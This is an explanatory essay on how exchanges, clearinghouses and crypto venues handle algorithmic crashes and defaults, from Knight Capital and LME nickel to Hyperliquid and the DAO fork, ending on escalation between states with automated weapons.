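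The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so if a customer wanted 100 shares, it bought 100 and kept buying. The SEC (2013) found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading to try to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares, ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

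Simple checks would have helped, but Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the firm also had no control to halt a system when that system behaved abnormally. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

Most of Knight's trades stood. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent. The 2010 rules also made clear that a system failure could justify cancellation only if the system belonged to the exchange, not if it was a trader's own program.

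Knight lost an average of a little over $1 per share traded. A rule based on how far a price has strayed will miss most trades of this kind, because each one looks normal on its own. The firms that traded with Knight had done nothing unusual. To undo the damage, the exchanges would have had to cancel an enormous number of trades made at reasonable prices, putting thousands of people in B's position. Knight bore the cost of its mistake instead.

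### Nickel

The LME faced the opposite situation in March 2022, when nickel prices had become extreme but traders on both sides intended their trades. The main cause was a short squeeze rather than a faulty program. Several large traders, including the Chinese metals company Tsingshan, had sold nickel for future delivery at fixed prices, so they lost money when the price rose. As Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed nickel up, they bought contracts to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Many of the positions were private contracts outside the LME, and the exchange could not see them.

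Nickel for delivery in three months opened on 7 March at just under $30,000 a tonne and closed at $48,078. It peaked at $101,365 at 6:08 the next morning, London time.

The LME had price bands, but its staff treated them as a check for typing errors and faulty algorithms. If the system rejected an order, the trader could call and confirm that he meant it. That night, so many traders wanted to deal at higher prices that junior staff in Hong Kong suspended the nickel bands at about 4:49 a.m. Over the next 80 minutes, the price rose from $60,000 to more than $100,000. Senior managers in London did not learn of the suspension until around the following day, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets.

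Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and found no news that explained the price. The more urgent problem was at LME Clear, the clearinghouse that guarantees the exchange's trades. It demands more collateral from members as their losses grow, and at the new prices they would have had to post another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. LME Clear expected at least five of them to default. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

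Chamberlain then had to decide what to do about the trades already made. One option at the meeting was to let them stand while LME Clear calculated collateral from the previous day's closing price, which would have required only about $570 million. LME Clear's chief executive objected that it would then hold too little money if members failed, and he thought even this smaller demand might cause defaults. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the close on 7 March, the last point at which he believed it was sound, and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* puts their value at $12 billion. The nickel market stayed shut until 16 March, by which time Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company.

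Since 2021, Elliott had expected the price of nickel to rise, and it had bought the right to purchase the metal at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. On the morning of 8 March, Elliott was selling nickel at several times that price. It sued the LME for $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street sued for $15 million, according to the High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023).

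The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Elliott had complained that the LME should have consulted the traders who stood to lose, but the judges accepted that the exchange would have learned nothing new from this, as Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023) reported. They also held that Chamberlain could conclude the market was disorderly without knowing why the price had risen or that his own staff had suspended the bands.

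Elliott appealed and lost again in October 2024. The appeal judges agreed with Elliott that its unfinished trades were property, which the High Court had denied. But Elliott had owned them subject to the LME's power to cancel, so the cancellation did not infringe its rights, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

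In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls before and during the crisis. It was the first time the FCA had fined a British exchange. The FCA found that the LME had not trained its overnight staff to recognise when genuine trades were a sign of disorder, or to alert senior managers when they were.

### Does cancelling rescue the careless?

Traders who lose from a cancellation often object that it saves people who took foolish risks at the expense of people who trusted the price. In the nickel case, Elliott argued that the LME had acted for an improper purpose, and the courts considered whether it had favoured one group of traders over another.

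The objection is weak for the most extreme trades of May 2010. Accenture traded at one cent and above $30 in the same second, so nobody could sensibly rely on the lower price. Cancelling such a trade takes away the buyer's windfall, but it really hurts only buyers who have already resold the shares or hedged the purchase.

It is much stronger for nickel. Elliott had forecast correctly, paid for its options and found willing buyers. The traders on the losing side had taken on more risk than they could easily bear, and the exchange had switched off its own safeguard. Traders are allowed to profit from a rival's bad bet, though Lord Justice Males, who wrote the appeal judgment, may have been right to say of the squeeze that "vultures are circling round a wounded beast".

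The LME replied that it had acted for the whole market, and the judges agreed. If several members had defaulted, LME Clear would have taken over their positions and eventually had to buy nickel to close them. Its purchases would have raised the price and caused more defaults, which the LME's side called a "death spiral". This is a serious answer, because the profits of winners such as Elliott would have been worth less if LME Clear, which guaranteed them, had run short of money.

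The High Court also stressed that Elliott and Jane Street were experienced firms that had agreed to the LME's rules and could have traded elsewhere. The Court of Appeal gave this less weight, reasoning that a firm can accept an exchange's power to cancel trades without accepting unlawful cancellations.

The LME clearly had to act that morning, but it is less clear that it had to cancel all the trades, since LME Clear could have asked for $570 million instead of $19.75 billion. The courts did not settle this, because they had to decide whether the choice was lawful and rational, not whether it was the best one, and they gave the exchange some latitude as the expert. The LME's reply also does not address the effect on future behaviour. Traders with very large losing positions may have learned that an exchange will cancel trades if those traders' failure would threaten everyone else. Knight's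 size did not save it this way, partly because the US exchanges had set their thresholds for cancelling trades beforehand.

The LME has since added preventive measures. It now collects weekly reports on large private positions and stops a metal's price from moving more than 15 percent from the previous day's close, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Nickel closed at $28,919 on 4 March 2022. Under that limit, it could have risen to about $33,300 on 7 March and $38,200 on 8 March, far below the actual peak of $101,365. Traders caught in the squeeze would still have needed to buy nickel and might have found nobody willing to sell at the permitted price. But the collateral they owed would have grown over several days instead of overnight, leaving more time to arrange the bank support that Tsingshan eventually received.

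## How do clearinghouses keep one trader's failure from spreading?

Exchanges let most bad trades stand, so somebody has to pay for them. Knight Capital could pay for its error in 2012, but a trader who loses more than he owns cannot, and the people he owes may then be unable to pay their own debts. A clearinghouse is meant to stop defaults from spreading this way. It doesn't change the price, so the investor who sold her shares at $25 still loses out, but it makes sure she is paid even if the buyer goes bankrupt before settlement.

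### Standing between buyer and seller

Clearing begins with novation, which replaces the contract between a buyer and a seller with two new ones. The clearinghouse buys from the seller under one contract and sells to the buyer under the other. Regulators therefore call it a central counterparty, or CCP. Because each of its purchases has a matching sale, it neither gains nor loses when prices move, as long as everyone pays.

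Novation also makes netting possible: offsetting what a firm owes against what others owe it. Suppose A owes B $50 million, B owes C $40 million and C owes A $45 million. If A fails to pay, B is short $50 million and may be unable to pay C. With a clearinghouse in the middle, A and C each owe it $5 million and it owes B $10 million. If A then fails to pay, the clearinghouse is short $5 million, but B still gets its $10 million.

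To cover such gaps, the clearinghouse collects collateral, known as margin, from its members, mostly large banks and brokers that also answer for their customers' trades. *The role of margins in centrally cleared derivatives markets* (Blanck, 2025), a staff paper from Sweden's central bank, distinguishes two kinds of margin. The first, variation margin, settles losses that have already happened, so debts don't build up over the life of the contract. If a member has agreed to buy electricity next year at €40 and the price falls to €38, it pays the €2 difference in cash, usually by the next day, and the clearinghouse passes the money to the member on the other side.

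Initial margin covers the losses a clearinghouse could suffer after a member stops paying, since prices can move before it finds somebody to take over the member's contracts. The clearinghouse estimates these losses from past prices. For exchange-traded derivatives, EU rules require enough initial margin to cover at least 99 percent of the estimated changes in value over at least two days, based on at least a year of price history.

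### Who pays when a member defaults

Initial margin is not meant to cover the most extreme price moves, so clearinghouses keep additional funds and use them in a fixed order called the "default waterfall". Suppose a member defaults and owes 100 after the clearinghouse has disposed of its positions.

| Source of money | Pays | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin | 60 | 40 |
| The defaulter's own contribution to the default fund | 10 | 30 |
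| The clearinghouse's capital | 5 | 25 |
| The surviving members' contributions to the default fund | 25 | 0 |

The members who were owed 100 receive it in full. The defaulter has paid 70, the clearinghouse's owners 5 and the surviving members 25. If there are ten survivors of equal size, each loses 2.50. Without clearing, a single trading partner holding the same margin would have lost 40, which might have ruined it. Clearing makes the loss bearable by dividing it, but the owners and survivors still pay the 30 that the defaulter couldn't. The survivors must also refill the fund, which puts another 25 of their money at risk if another member defaults.

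The order in which losses are covered also gives the clearinghouse a reason not to set margins too low. Once the defaulting member's own money runs out, the clearinghouse loses its capital before it can use the other members' contributions.

If the defaulter had owed 120, the prepaid money would have fallen 20 short. The clearinghouse could then demand more cash from the survivors, up to a limit in its rules. If that still wasn't enough, it might pay winning traders less than they had earned or cancel some of their contracts, much as some cryptocurrency venues forcibly close winning positions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has asked them how ready they are to use such tools on a failing clearinghouse. Their plans for cash calls were the most developed, according to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026).

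### The default of Einar Aas

Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader and member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy drove them apart. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the gap widened by €5.56 that day. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered changes of up to about €4.

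Nasdaq demanded more margin the same day. Aas could not pay in full, and at 8:20 the next morning Nasdaq declared him in default. It then invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his positions in a closed auction, because selling them openly might have moved prices further. FOW's *Nasdaq Clearing resorts to default funds* (2018) reported that Aas told the local press Nasdaq had "forcibly sold" his entire portfolio on Wednesday evening.

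The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq's capital covered the first €7 million, and the members' default fund covered the other €107 million, which used up nearly two-thirds of the fund. Members had until 17 September to refill it or face default themselves, according to Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power*, and all of them paid. The Finnish energy company Fortum put in about €20 million and Norway's Statkraft €5 million, according to Sweetcrude Reports (2018).

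Clearing worked here in that the market stayed open and the other members could all pay. But Aas's portfolio had accounted for less than 5 percent of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodities business. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, compares his default with the investment bank Lehman Brothers' default in 2008. Lehman's interest rate contracts in London had a face value of $9 trillion. Closing them used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted for them and cost the other members nothing.

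Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced and belonged to an enormous market, whereas Aas had one concentrated bet in a small market where few firms could take it over. Nasdaq had charged him nothing extra for the size of his position and had given him a 50 percent margin discount on the assumption that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. His bet relied on nearly the same assumption, so his margin was too small when the bet failed.

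Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million for serious deficiencies, including insufficient margin calls. A court reduced the fine to SEK 250 million, according to the regulator's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established whether the error it found in the margin calculation contributed to the losses.

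### When margin calls spread the trouble

Margin protects the clearinghouse by taking cash from members when cash is hardest to find. A firm that doesn't have enough must sell assets or close its positions. Either can push prices further against traders who hold the same positions, which leads to more margin calls. Programs that sell because prices have fallen create a similar loop, but here a safeguard drives it. The sums can be very large, as Walker (2026) reported of the clearinghouse for US shares in *NSCC issues record $27.6bn margin call in Q2*.

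Margin calls can also endanger otherwise healthy firms. Electricity producers often sell futures to fix a price for power they have yet to generate. When prices soared in 2022, they lost money on the futures. They could expect to earn it back when they sold the power, but the clearinghouse required margin immediately. Collateral requirements at Nasdaq Clearing rose from about SEK 25 billion to SEK 180 billion, according to FX Empire's *Sweden to offer 23 billion in liquidity guarantees to energy firms*.

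Bloomberg's *Nordic Utilities Get €33 Billion Backstops as Power Markets Fray* reported that Finland's economy minister saw the ingredients for "an energy-industry Lehman Brothers". Sweden offered to guarantee up to SEK 250 billion in loans to power companies. None used the scheme, according to *State credit guarantees for electricity producers* from Riksgälden, the Swedish debt office that ran it. The guarantees may have been unnecessary, or their existence may have kept lenders calm.

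The nickel crisis that March had followed a similar course. By cancelling the trades, the exchange was partly protecting its members from their own clearinghouse's margin call.

Economists disagree about which kind of margin is to blame. After the market turmoil of March 2020, many blamed the models that set initial margin, because they raise requirements when prices become volatile. Gurrola-Perez argues that this focus is wrong because variation margin drives most calls. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) supports him on the amounts. In its hypothetical crisis, UK clearinghouses called for about £90 billion in variation margin and only £8.4 billion in initial margin. For a firm that has to pay by the next morning, only the total matters. But clearinghouses pass variation margin on to the winning side and keep initial margin locked up, so initial margin may drain more cash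 from the financial system as a whole, even though the sum is smaller.

Rivals might provoke margin calls on purpose. Nicolai, a finance researcher in Oslo, shows in a theoretical paper that a trader could make a small trade to move the price, wait for the margin rule to force others to sell, then reverse the trade at a profit.

### One institution that must not fail

Clearing protects firms from one another by making all of them depend on the clearinghouse. Clearinghouses rarely fail. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three cases in 50 years, in France in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. Each time, prices had been unusually volatile for weeks and members failed to meet margin calls. The Hong Kong clearinghouse stayed shut for four days until the government put in HK$1 billion.

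A failure today could spread further because many of the same banks belong to several of the 14 clearinghouses that the FSB lists as systemically important in more than one jurisdiction. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), also stresses this link. In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses rehearsed the default of one imaginary member they all shared. Their procedures still differed, and some relied on email, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). Such procedures could make it harder to get good prices at auction, particularly if the same few banks had to bid in dozens of auctions at once.

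The Bank of England's stress test is more reassuring about whether clearinghouses have enough money to absorb a default. It combined a market shock of a severity expected once in 3,500 cases with the default of the two members whose failure would cost each clearinghouse most. All three UK clearinghouses had enough prepaid resources. The Bank then added the cost of selling large positions in thin markets, which was the problem with Aas's portfolio. At LME Clear, this raised the share of the default fund used from 12 to 53 percent. In a separate exercise with about 1,000 severe scenarios, fewer than ten exhausted the prepaid resources of any UK clearinghouse.

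The Bank based these scenarios on historical data, as Nasdaq had done when setting its margins, but deliberately included some that broke past correlations. It mainly tested whether clearinghouses could bear the losses. It relied on a questionnaire and its regular supervision, rather than a full test, to assess whether they would have enough cash when they needed it.

If prepaid money and cash calls both fail, the remaining help is public. Some authorities told the FSB that their plans include temporary public funding, which they would recover afterwards. Governments and central banks have often stepped in before a clearinghouse was in danger, to help the firms that owed margin. The ECB's *Lessons learned from initial margin calls during the March 2020 market turmoil* describes public intervention as crucial in stemming the stress that month. In September 2022, the Bank of England bought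 government bonds after pension funds had to sell theirs to meet collateral demands, only some of which came from a clearinghouse. A central bank can do this because it creates the currency in which the debts are owed.

### What rivals must agree to in advance

Fortum and Statkraft paid for someone else's losing bet. They had accepted this risk when they joined, in return for not having to investigate other members' finances. After the loss, refusing to pay would have put them in default too. Rival states that wanted to share the losses from an accidental clash would find these terms hard to copy.

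Members hand over collateral before anyone knows who will fail, because a bankrupt trader can't pay afterwards and the other members might not want to. To do the same, two hostile states would need a third party they both trusted to hold their assets, and neither could withdraw them in a crisis, when it would want them most. The third party would also have to know how much risk each state was taking. Nasdaq could do this for Aas by recalculating his losses as prices moved, but armies conceal what their systems can do.

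Pooling losses also requires a common unit for measuring them. A euro is worth the same to a creditor whether it comes from Aas, Nasdaq or Fortum, so each layer of the waterfall can cover what the one before it could not. States have no agreed price for a sunken ship and its crew. They sometimes settle on a sum later, as with reparations, but a clearinghouse has to calculate every day what each member owes. This is less of a problem for a cyberattack whose main effect is lost business.

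A clearinghouse's power to close out a failed member's positions may be the hardest to reproduce between states. Nasdaq took over Aas's portfolio and sold it within two days, without his consent, which stopped his losses from growing at the other members' expense. The equivalent between states would be a body that could withdraw a country's automated weapons from a confrontation against its will, but a country, unlike Aas, could fight back.

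## What happens in automated markets that lack these protections?

Some automated markets have no common halt, nobody who can cancel trades, or no clearinghouse. These markets matter most to the comparison with rival states because they use trading algorithms without some of the usual protections. If their crashes are deeper and last longer, the protections probably explain much of the quick recovery seen in other markets. If not, something else must explain it.

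Other factors make it hard to tell how much the missing protections contributed to these crashes. Cryptocurrency traders can borrow far more than traders on a conventional exchange, so a modest fall in prices can ruin them. Some of the crashes happened when few people were trading, and thin markets swing widely whatever their rules. The participants ranged from bank staff covering an unfamiliar currency to private individuals, and all of these markets had at least some protection.

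### Sterling in October 2016

In 2016, people and firms traded more than $5 trillion of currency a day, part of it in the spot market, where money changes hands immediately. This market has no central exchange. Banks and other dealers quote prices to customers and trade with one another on several platforms, so nobody can stop trading for everyone. Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* that a currency can have different prices at the same moment and that dealers have no duty to keep trading.

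Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, heavy selling pushed the pound from $1.26 to about $1.25 in eight seconds. Trading was still orderly, but then buyers almost disappeared. The pound fell nearly 10 percent within about 40 seconds and regained most of the loss within ten minutes, according to Bank of England economists Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*.

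They also estimated that this much selling would normally move the price by 1.03 to 2.87 percent, depending on the assumptions. The fall of 1.8 percent in the first 15 seconds is within that range, but the rest of the crash was far too large to fit the estimate. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from buyers withdrawing, as in the US crash of 2010.

Schroeder and colleagues could see who withdrew because British regulators collect records of currency derivatives, which are mostly agreements to exchange money at a later date. Dealers' trading in sterling-dollar derivatives fell below 1 percent of its normal volume, and the cost of buying and reselling rose about 60-fold. Dealers normally pass on the risk of customers' trades by trading with each other. These trades fell from 61 percent of the market to 2 percent, so a dealer who bought pounds from a customer was likely to be stuck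 with them. Hedge funds and asset managers did buy without any official telling them to, though at worse prices for the sellers.

One part of the market did have an automatic halt, and it may have made things worse. Sterling futures trade on CME's system in Chicago, which paused about twice and then halted after the first 15 seconds of the fall, according to Massad (2016), *Remarks of Chairman Timothy Massad before the Conference on the Evolving Structure*. Some currency dealers use the futures price as a guide to their own. When it stopped moving, they were less sure what a pound was worth and had more reason to stop quoting. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) investigated the crash and concluded that the futures halt and the lack of buyers on the main spot platform "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity" (quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*). Noss and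 colleagues, however, thought it difficult to know how much weight to give the pause.

An outage on 28 November 2025, when CME's futures exchange and the spot currency platform EBS both failed, gives the idea some support. *CME outage sparks FX soul search* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened to two to four times its normal size for currencies with active futures, even though currency futures amount to only about 2 percent of the volume in spot and similar trades. Because EBS failed too, the effect of losing the futures market alone is unclear. But the outage suggests that dealers depend heavily on a few sources of prices, and a halt on one venue can deprive all the others of such a source. CME has urged other currency platforms to adopt circuit breakers, as FX Markets' *CME calls for circuit breakers across FX platforms* reported, but it cannot make them do so.

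Because there was no central venue, people also disagreed about how far the pound had fallen. Thomson Reuters confirmed a low of $1.1491 on its platform, according to Markets Media, while other data providers showed $1.12 or even $1.06. If a customer had told her bank to sell once the pound reached $1.15, the bank needed to know whether it ever had. A group of banks tried to agree on $1.18 as the official low, more than 4 percent above some actual trades, according to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*. This was a makeshift version of an exchange's rules on erroneous trades, except that the banks choosing the cutoff were themselves affected by it.

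The BIS found that no major financial institution suffered material losses, but some customers did. The retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, about 5 percent of its net profit, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*.

The missing backstops don't explain all of this. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) places significant weight on the time of day. It was night in London, and the people trading sterling in Asia had lower risk limits and knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions.

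### How cryptocurrency venues close losing bets

Much cryptocurrency trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders put up a deposit, called margin, and some venues let them bet up to 125 times that amount, compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock index futures in Chicago (Chitra 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). At 125 times, a price move of 0.8 percent against the trader wipes out the deposit.

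These venues have no separate clearinghouse to demand more money from members. Instead, their software liquidates a losing bet, meaning it closes the bet before the deposit runs out. In Chitra's example, a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a coin will rise.

| Fall in the coin's price | What is left of the deposit | What the venue does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $500 | Nothing |
| 9 percent | $100 | Sells the position |
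| 10 percent | $0 | Breaks even if it sells at this price |
| 12 percent | $200 short | Has to find the $200 elsewhere |

The trader reaches the last row if the price drops too fast for the venue to sell in time, or if nobody wants to buy. Liquidation can itself cause this, because each forced sale pushes the price closer to the level at which the venue must liquidate another trader. Margin calls at a clearinghouse can create the same loop, but members there have hours to find more cash.

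Most venues keep an insurance fund for such shortfalls. Hyperliquid, a large venue that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers), has a backstop vault that takes over a position when the trader's remaining money falls below two-thirds of the required minimum. If the vault can't cover the loss, the venue turns to auto-deleveraging, which makes winning traders cover the shortfall. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* (2026) describes the order of these steps.

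Suppose another trader had bet $10,000 that the coin would fall. After a 12 percent drop she should have made $1,200, but the loser had only $1,000 to pay her. In the simplest version of auto-deleveraging, the venue closes both bets as if the price had fallen only 10 percent. She gets $1,000 and gives up the other $200, so no shortfall remains. Nobody has to sell on the falling market, so this step can slow the spiral that liquidation feeds.

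But it also ends her bet without her consent. If she owned $10,000 of the coin and had made the bet to protect herself, she now has the coin without the protection. She may sell it, which pushes the price down again. A stock exchange creates a similar problem when it cancels one of a pair of trades.

The venue also has to choose which winning traders' positions to close first. Almost all venues rank traders by their profit multiplied by their borrowing, a formula the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016. This process can make an individual pay for a stranger's bankruptcy. A clearinghouse can also cut winners' gains as a last resort, but it first uses money its members paid in advance, and its members are mostly large firms.

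### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

All of these mechanisms operated at once on 10 October 2025, after the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports. Venues liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest such total in cryptocurrency's history, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That figure is the full value of the positions, and the traders' own deposits were only a fraction of it.

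Bitcoin fell about 10 percent within minutes, but smaller coins fell much further. The newsletter writer Molly White cites a trading firm's estimate that the median coin lost about 54 percent. She also cites a report that standing orders on major exchanges shrank by more than 80 percent, as market makers were accused of withdrawing when traders needed them most. Some coins fell 90 percent on certain exchanges and rebounded within minutes, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

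On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra reconstructed the episode and found that the venue took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. Hyperliquid's public ledger makes such an audit possible. Binance, a larger venue, also used auto-deleveraging, and Chitra's comparison suggests that its use was even more excessive. However, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot check each of Binance's decisions.

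Chitra reports that by late November the total value of open bets on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's treatment of winners. This explanation is doubtful if Binance treated winners worse, though customers may be more likely to leave an exchange when they can see exactly what it did to them.

It is also hard to tell how much of the crash the algorithms caused. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven such episodes and classes this as one of two with an outside trigger, because prices had not shown the usual signs of growing instability beforehand. According to the paper, that label describes a pattern in prices and does not establish a cause. Tariffs gave people a real reason to sell, and bitcoin did not simply bounce back. By late November it had lost about half a trillion dollars in value,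 according to Fortune (2025), although new worries had emerged by then.

### When a venue can choose whether to pay

Two smaller crashes in 2026 show how much can depend on a company's decision.

Allium Research (2026), in *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*, and Galaxy Research, part of a cryptocurrency investment firm, reconstructed the first case. Trade.xyz runs a perpetual contract on Hyperliquid that follows the price of SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker. Seconds after early trading opened at 8 a.m. in Seoul on 28 July, somebody sold one SK Hynix share for 30 percent less than the previous day's closing price. Data providers passed the price on correctly, and Trade.xyz's software used it to judge which traders could still cover their losses.

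The software averaged several prices to smooth out errors, but its estimate still fell by more than 18 percent. The contract let traders bet up to ten times their deposit, and the fall was enough to wipe out anyone who had bet more than about five times. Hyperliquid liquidated roughly $60 million of positions in 990 accounts. Traders on the contract had not believed the price, and their orders stayed about 9 percent above it throughout. The share price recovered within two minutes.

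The next day Trade.xyz promised to cover losses caused by the anomaly, but said its system had worked as specified. It called the payment a "one-time discretionary decision". Galaxy Research thought the company could have justified paying nothing, but that its reputation was worth more than the cost because it ran more than 90 percent of this kind of market on Hyperliquid.

A fair payment is hard to work out because SK Hynix's shares really did fall that day, closing down 14.65 percent. A trader who had bet ten times her deposit would have lost everything by the afternoon anyway unless she had added money or got out in time, and the false price took away her chance to do either.

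By contrast, Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, refused to reverse trades after bitcoin's price crashed in its Canadian-dollar market in November. Heavy selling began in Kraken's Canadian-dollar markets on the evening of 20 November, universal time. Twelve hours later, bitcoin fell there to C$24,250, or about US$16,900, nearly 71 percent below its price elsewhere. Kraken said its platform had processed orders correctly (Cole, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*). Customers sold about 10.7 bitcoins in 122 trades at prices below the equivalent of US$20,000, and received roughly US$400,000 less than they would have on other markets.

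Kraken's decision followed its published *Exchange Trading Rules*, under which it uses no automatic circuit breakers but may suspend trading when prices move excessively. Trades are final and settle immediately, so the buyer can withdraw the coins at once. Kraken therefore lacks the day or more that US stock exchanges have to cancel trades, and by the time it tried to cancel one, the buyer might already have withdrawn the coins.

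It could still have paid the sellers with its own money. After the price of ether, another cryptocurrency, crashed on Kraken in February 2021, the company gave affected customers what it called "retention incentives", according to The Block's *What caused the ETH flash crash on Kraken?* (2021). Kraken insisted that these were not refunds. The term is probably accurate, since a company makes such payments when it thinks the customers are worth keeping, so customers cannot count on receiving them again.

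### The DAO: undoing a theft by majority

In 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain went beyond compensation to something close to reversal, although no official had the power to order it.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. It raised about $150 million in ether from some 11,000 investors. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the program to drain 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. This was a theft rather than a market crash, but the victims had the same problem as someone who sells at a terrible price on Kraken, because the system had recorded a valid transaction and no authority could take the money back.

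At first, a group of friendly hackers used similar methods to seize ether before the thief could, in order to protect it. Fortune (2016) reported that they partly succeeded. The victims were also lucky that the DAO's own rules prevented the thief from moving the money until 27 July, which gave everybody else more than five weeks to decide what to do.

Ethereum's ledger is copied across many computers, and operators called miners add new entries. If enough miners install software that moves the stolen ether to a new account, their shared ledger will show it there. This is called a hard fork, because anyone who keeps the old software ends up with a different ledger. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, refused to decide for everyone. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that the decision could not come from the foundation "or any other single entity".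 In an online poll of ether holders, 87 percent of the vote favoured the fork at the last count, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

The fork took place on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into an account from which investors could withdraw their share. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners adopted it. Some of the rest kept using the old ledger, arguing that a ledger people can rewrite by popular demand is not worth much. Their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

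The majority could therefore undo the theft only for those who accepted its version of the record. The method worked because the loss was an entry in a ledger, the thief could not yet spend the money, and most people wanted to use the same ledger as everyone else. It would have helped far less after a crash like Kraken's, where buyers could have withdrawn and resold their coins within minutes.

### What the missing protections change

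*Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) estimates that sterling fell at about 9 percent a minute, compared with about 1 percent a minute for US shares in 2010. It is less clear that markets without backstops also fall further. Sterling's total fall was about the same size as the Dow's, though a 10 percent move is far more unusual for a major currency. The most extreme prices appeared where there were hardly any buyers, with or without backstops: Accenture at one cent in 2010, a single SK Hynix share early in the morning, and bitcoin in Canadian dollars. Thin trading may explain more of the depth of these falls than missing halts do.

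Price bands are an exception, since a 5 percent band prevents a sudden 71 percent fall. But the selling on Kraken had gone on for 12 hours, and bands that follow the average price might have moved down as it fell. They would have helped there mainly by pausing trading, which would have given traders time to bring in Canadian dollars and buy.

The recoveries are better evidence that something other than a backstop can restore prices. The pound regained most of its loss with no common halt, and SK Hynix shares rebounded in two minutes. In both cases buyers returned because they expected to profit from a price they thought was too low. Cryptocurrencies recovered less fully in October 2025, but so did Korean shares in 2026, despite repeated halts. This was because investors in both markets were responding to real bad news.

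Missing backstops seem to make more difference to who bears the losses. A quick recovery did not help traders whose positions Hyperliquid had already closed, or customers whose banks had sold pounds near the bottom. Some winners also paid, because no clearinghouse stood between them and the losers. Large institutions were unharmed by the sterling crash, but in the SK Hynix case, Allium Research found that fourteen large accounts bore 57 percent of the losses, while the 748 smallest lost only $339,000 in total.

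Someone often improvised a remedy. Besides Trade.xyz's payment, Kraken's incentives and the fork, Hyperliquid repaid about $2 million after an outage in July 2025, according to Cointelegraph. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, since rescues attract more attention than losses that nobody repaid. But the rescuers had something to protect, usually their customers' trust or their own money. In March 2025, when a bet on a coin called JELLYJELLY threatened Hyperliquid's own vault, the operators of its network froze the market and settled the bets at a price they chose. That was the only one of these remedies that stopped trading during the trouble. The others took days or weeks to arrange, too slow to stop a crash like sterling's fall of nearly 10 percent in 40 seconds.

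## Can anything stop a fast escalation between states?

Even a lightly regulated cryptocurrency venue has operators who can freeze it, as Hyperliquid's did in March 2025, but two states whose automated weapons start firing at each other have no such operator. They do have telephone lines, naval agreements and sometimes a stronger country that wants them to stop. These have helped end or prevent fights, but nearly all work only if both governments choose to stop, and most take hours or days.

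### States without a ruler

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of life without government in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no "common power to keep them all in awe" have reason to fear one another, and that fear alone can lead them to fight. He gave the real example of kings, who kept forts and spies on one another's borders. But he thought their rivalry did less harm than life without government would do among individuals, because the kings' subjects could still work and trade.

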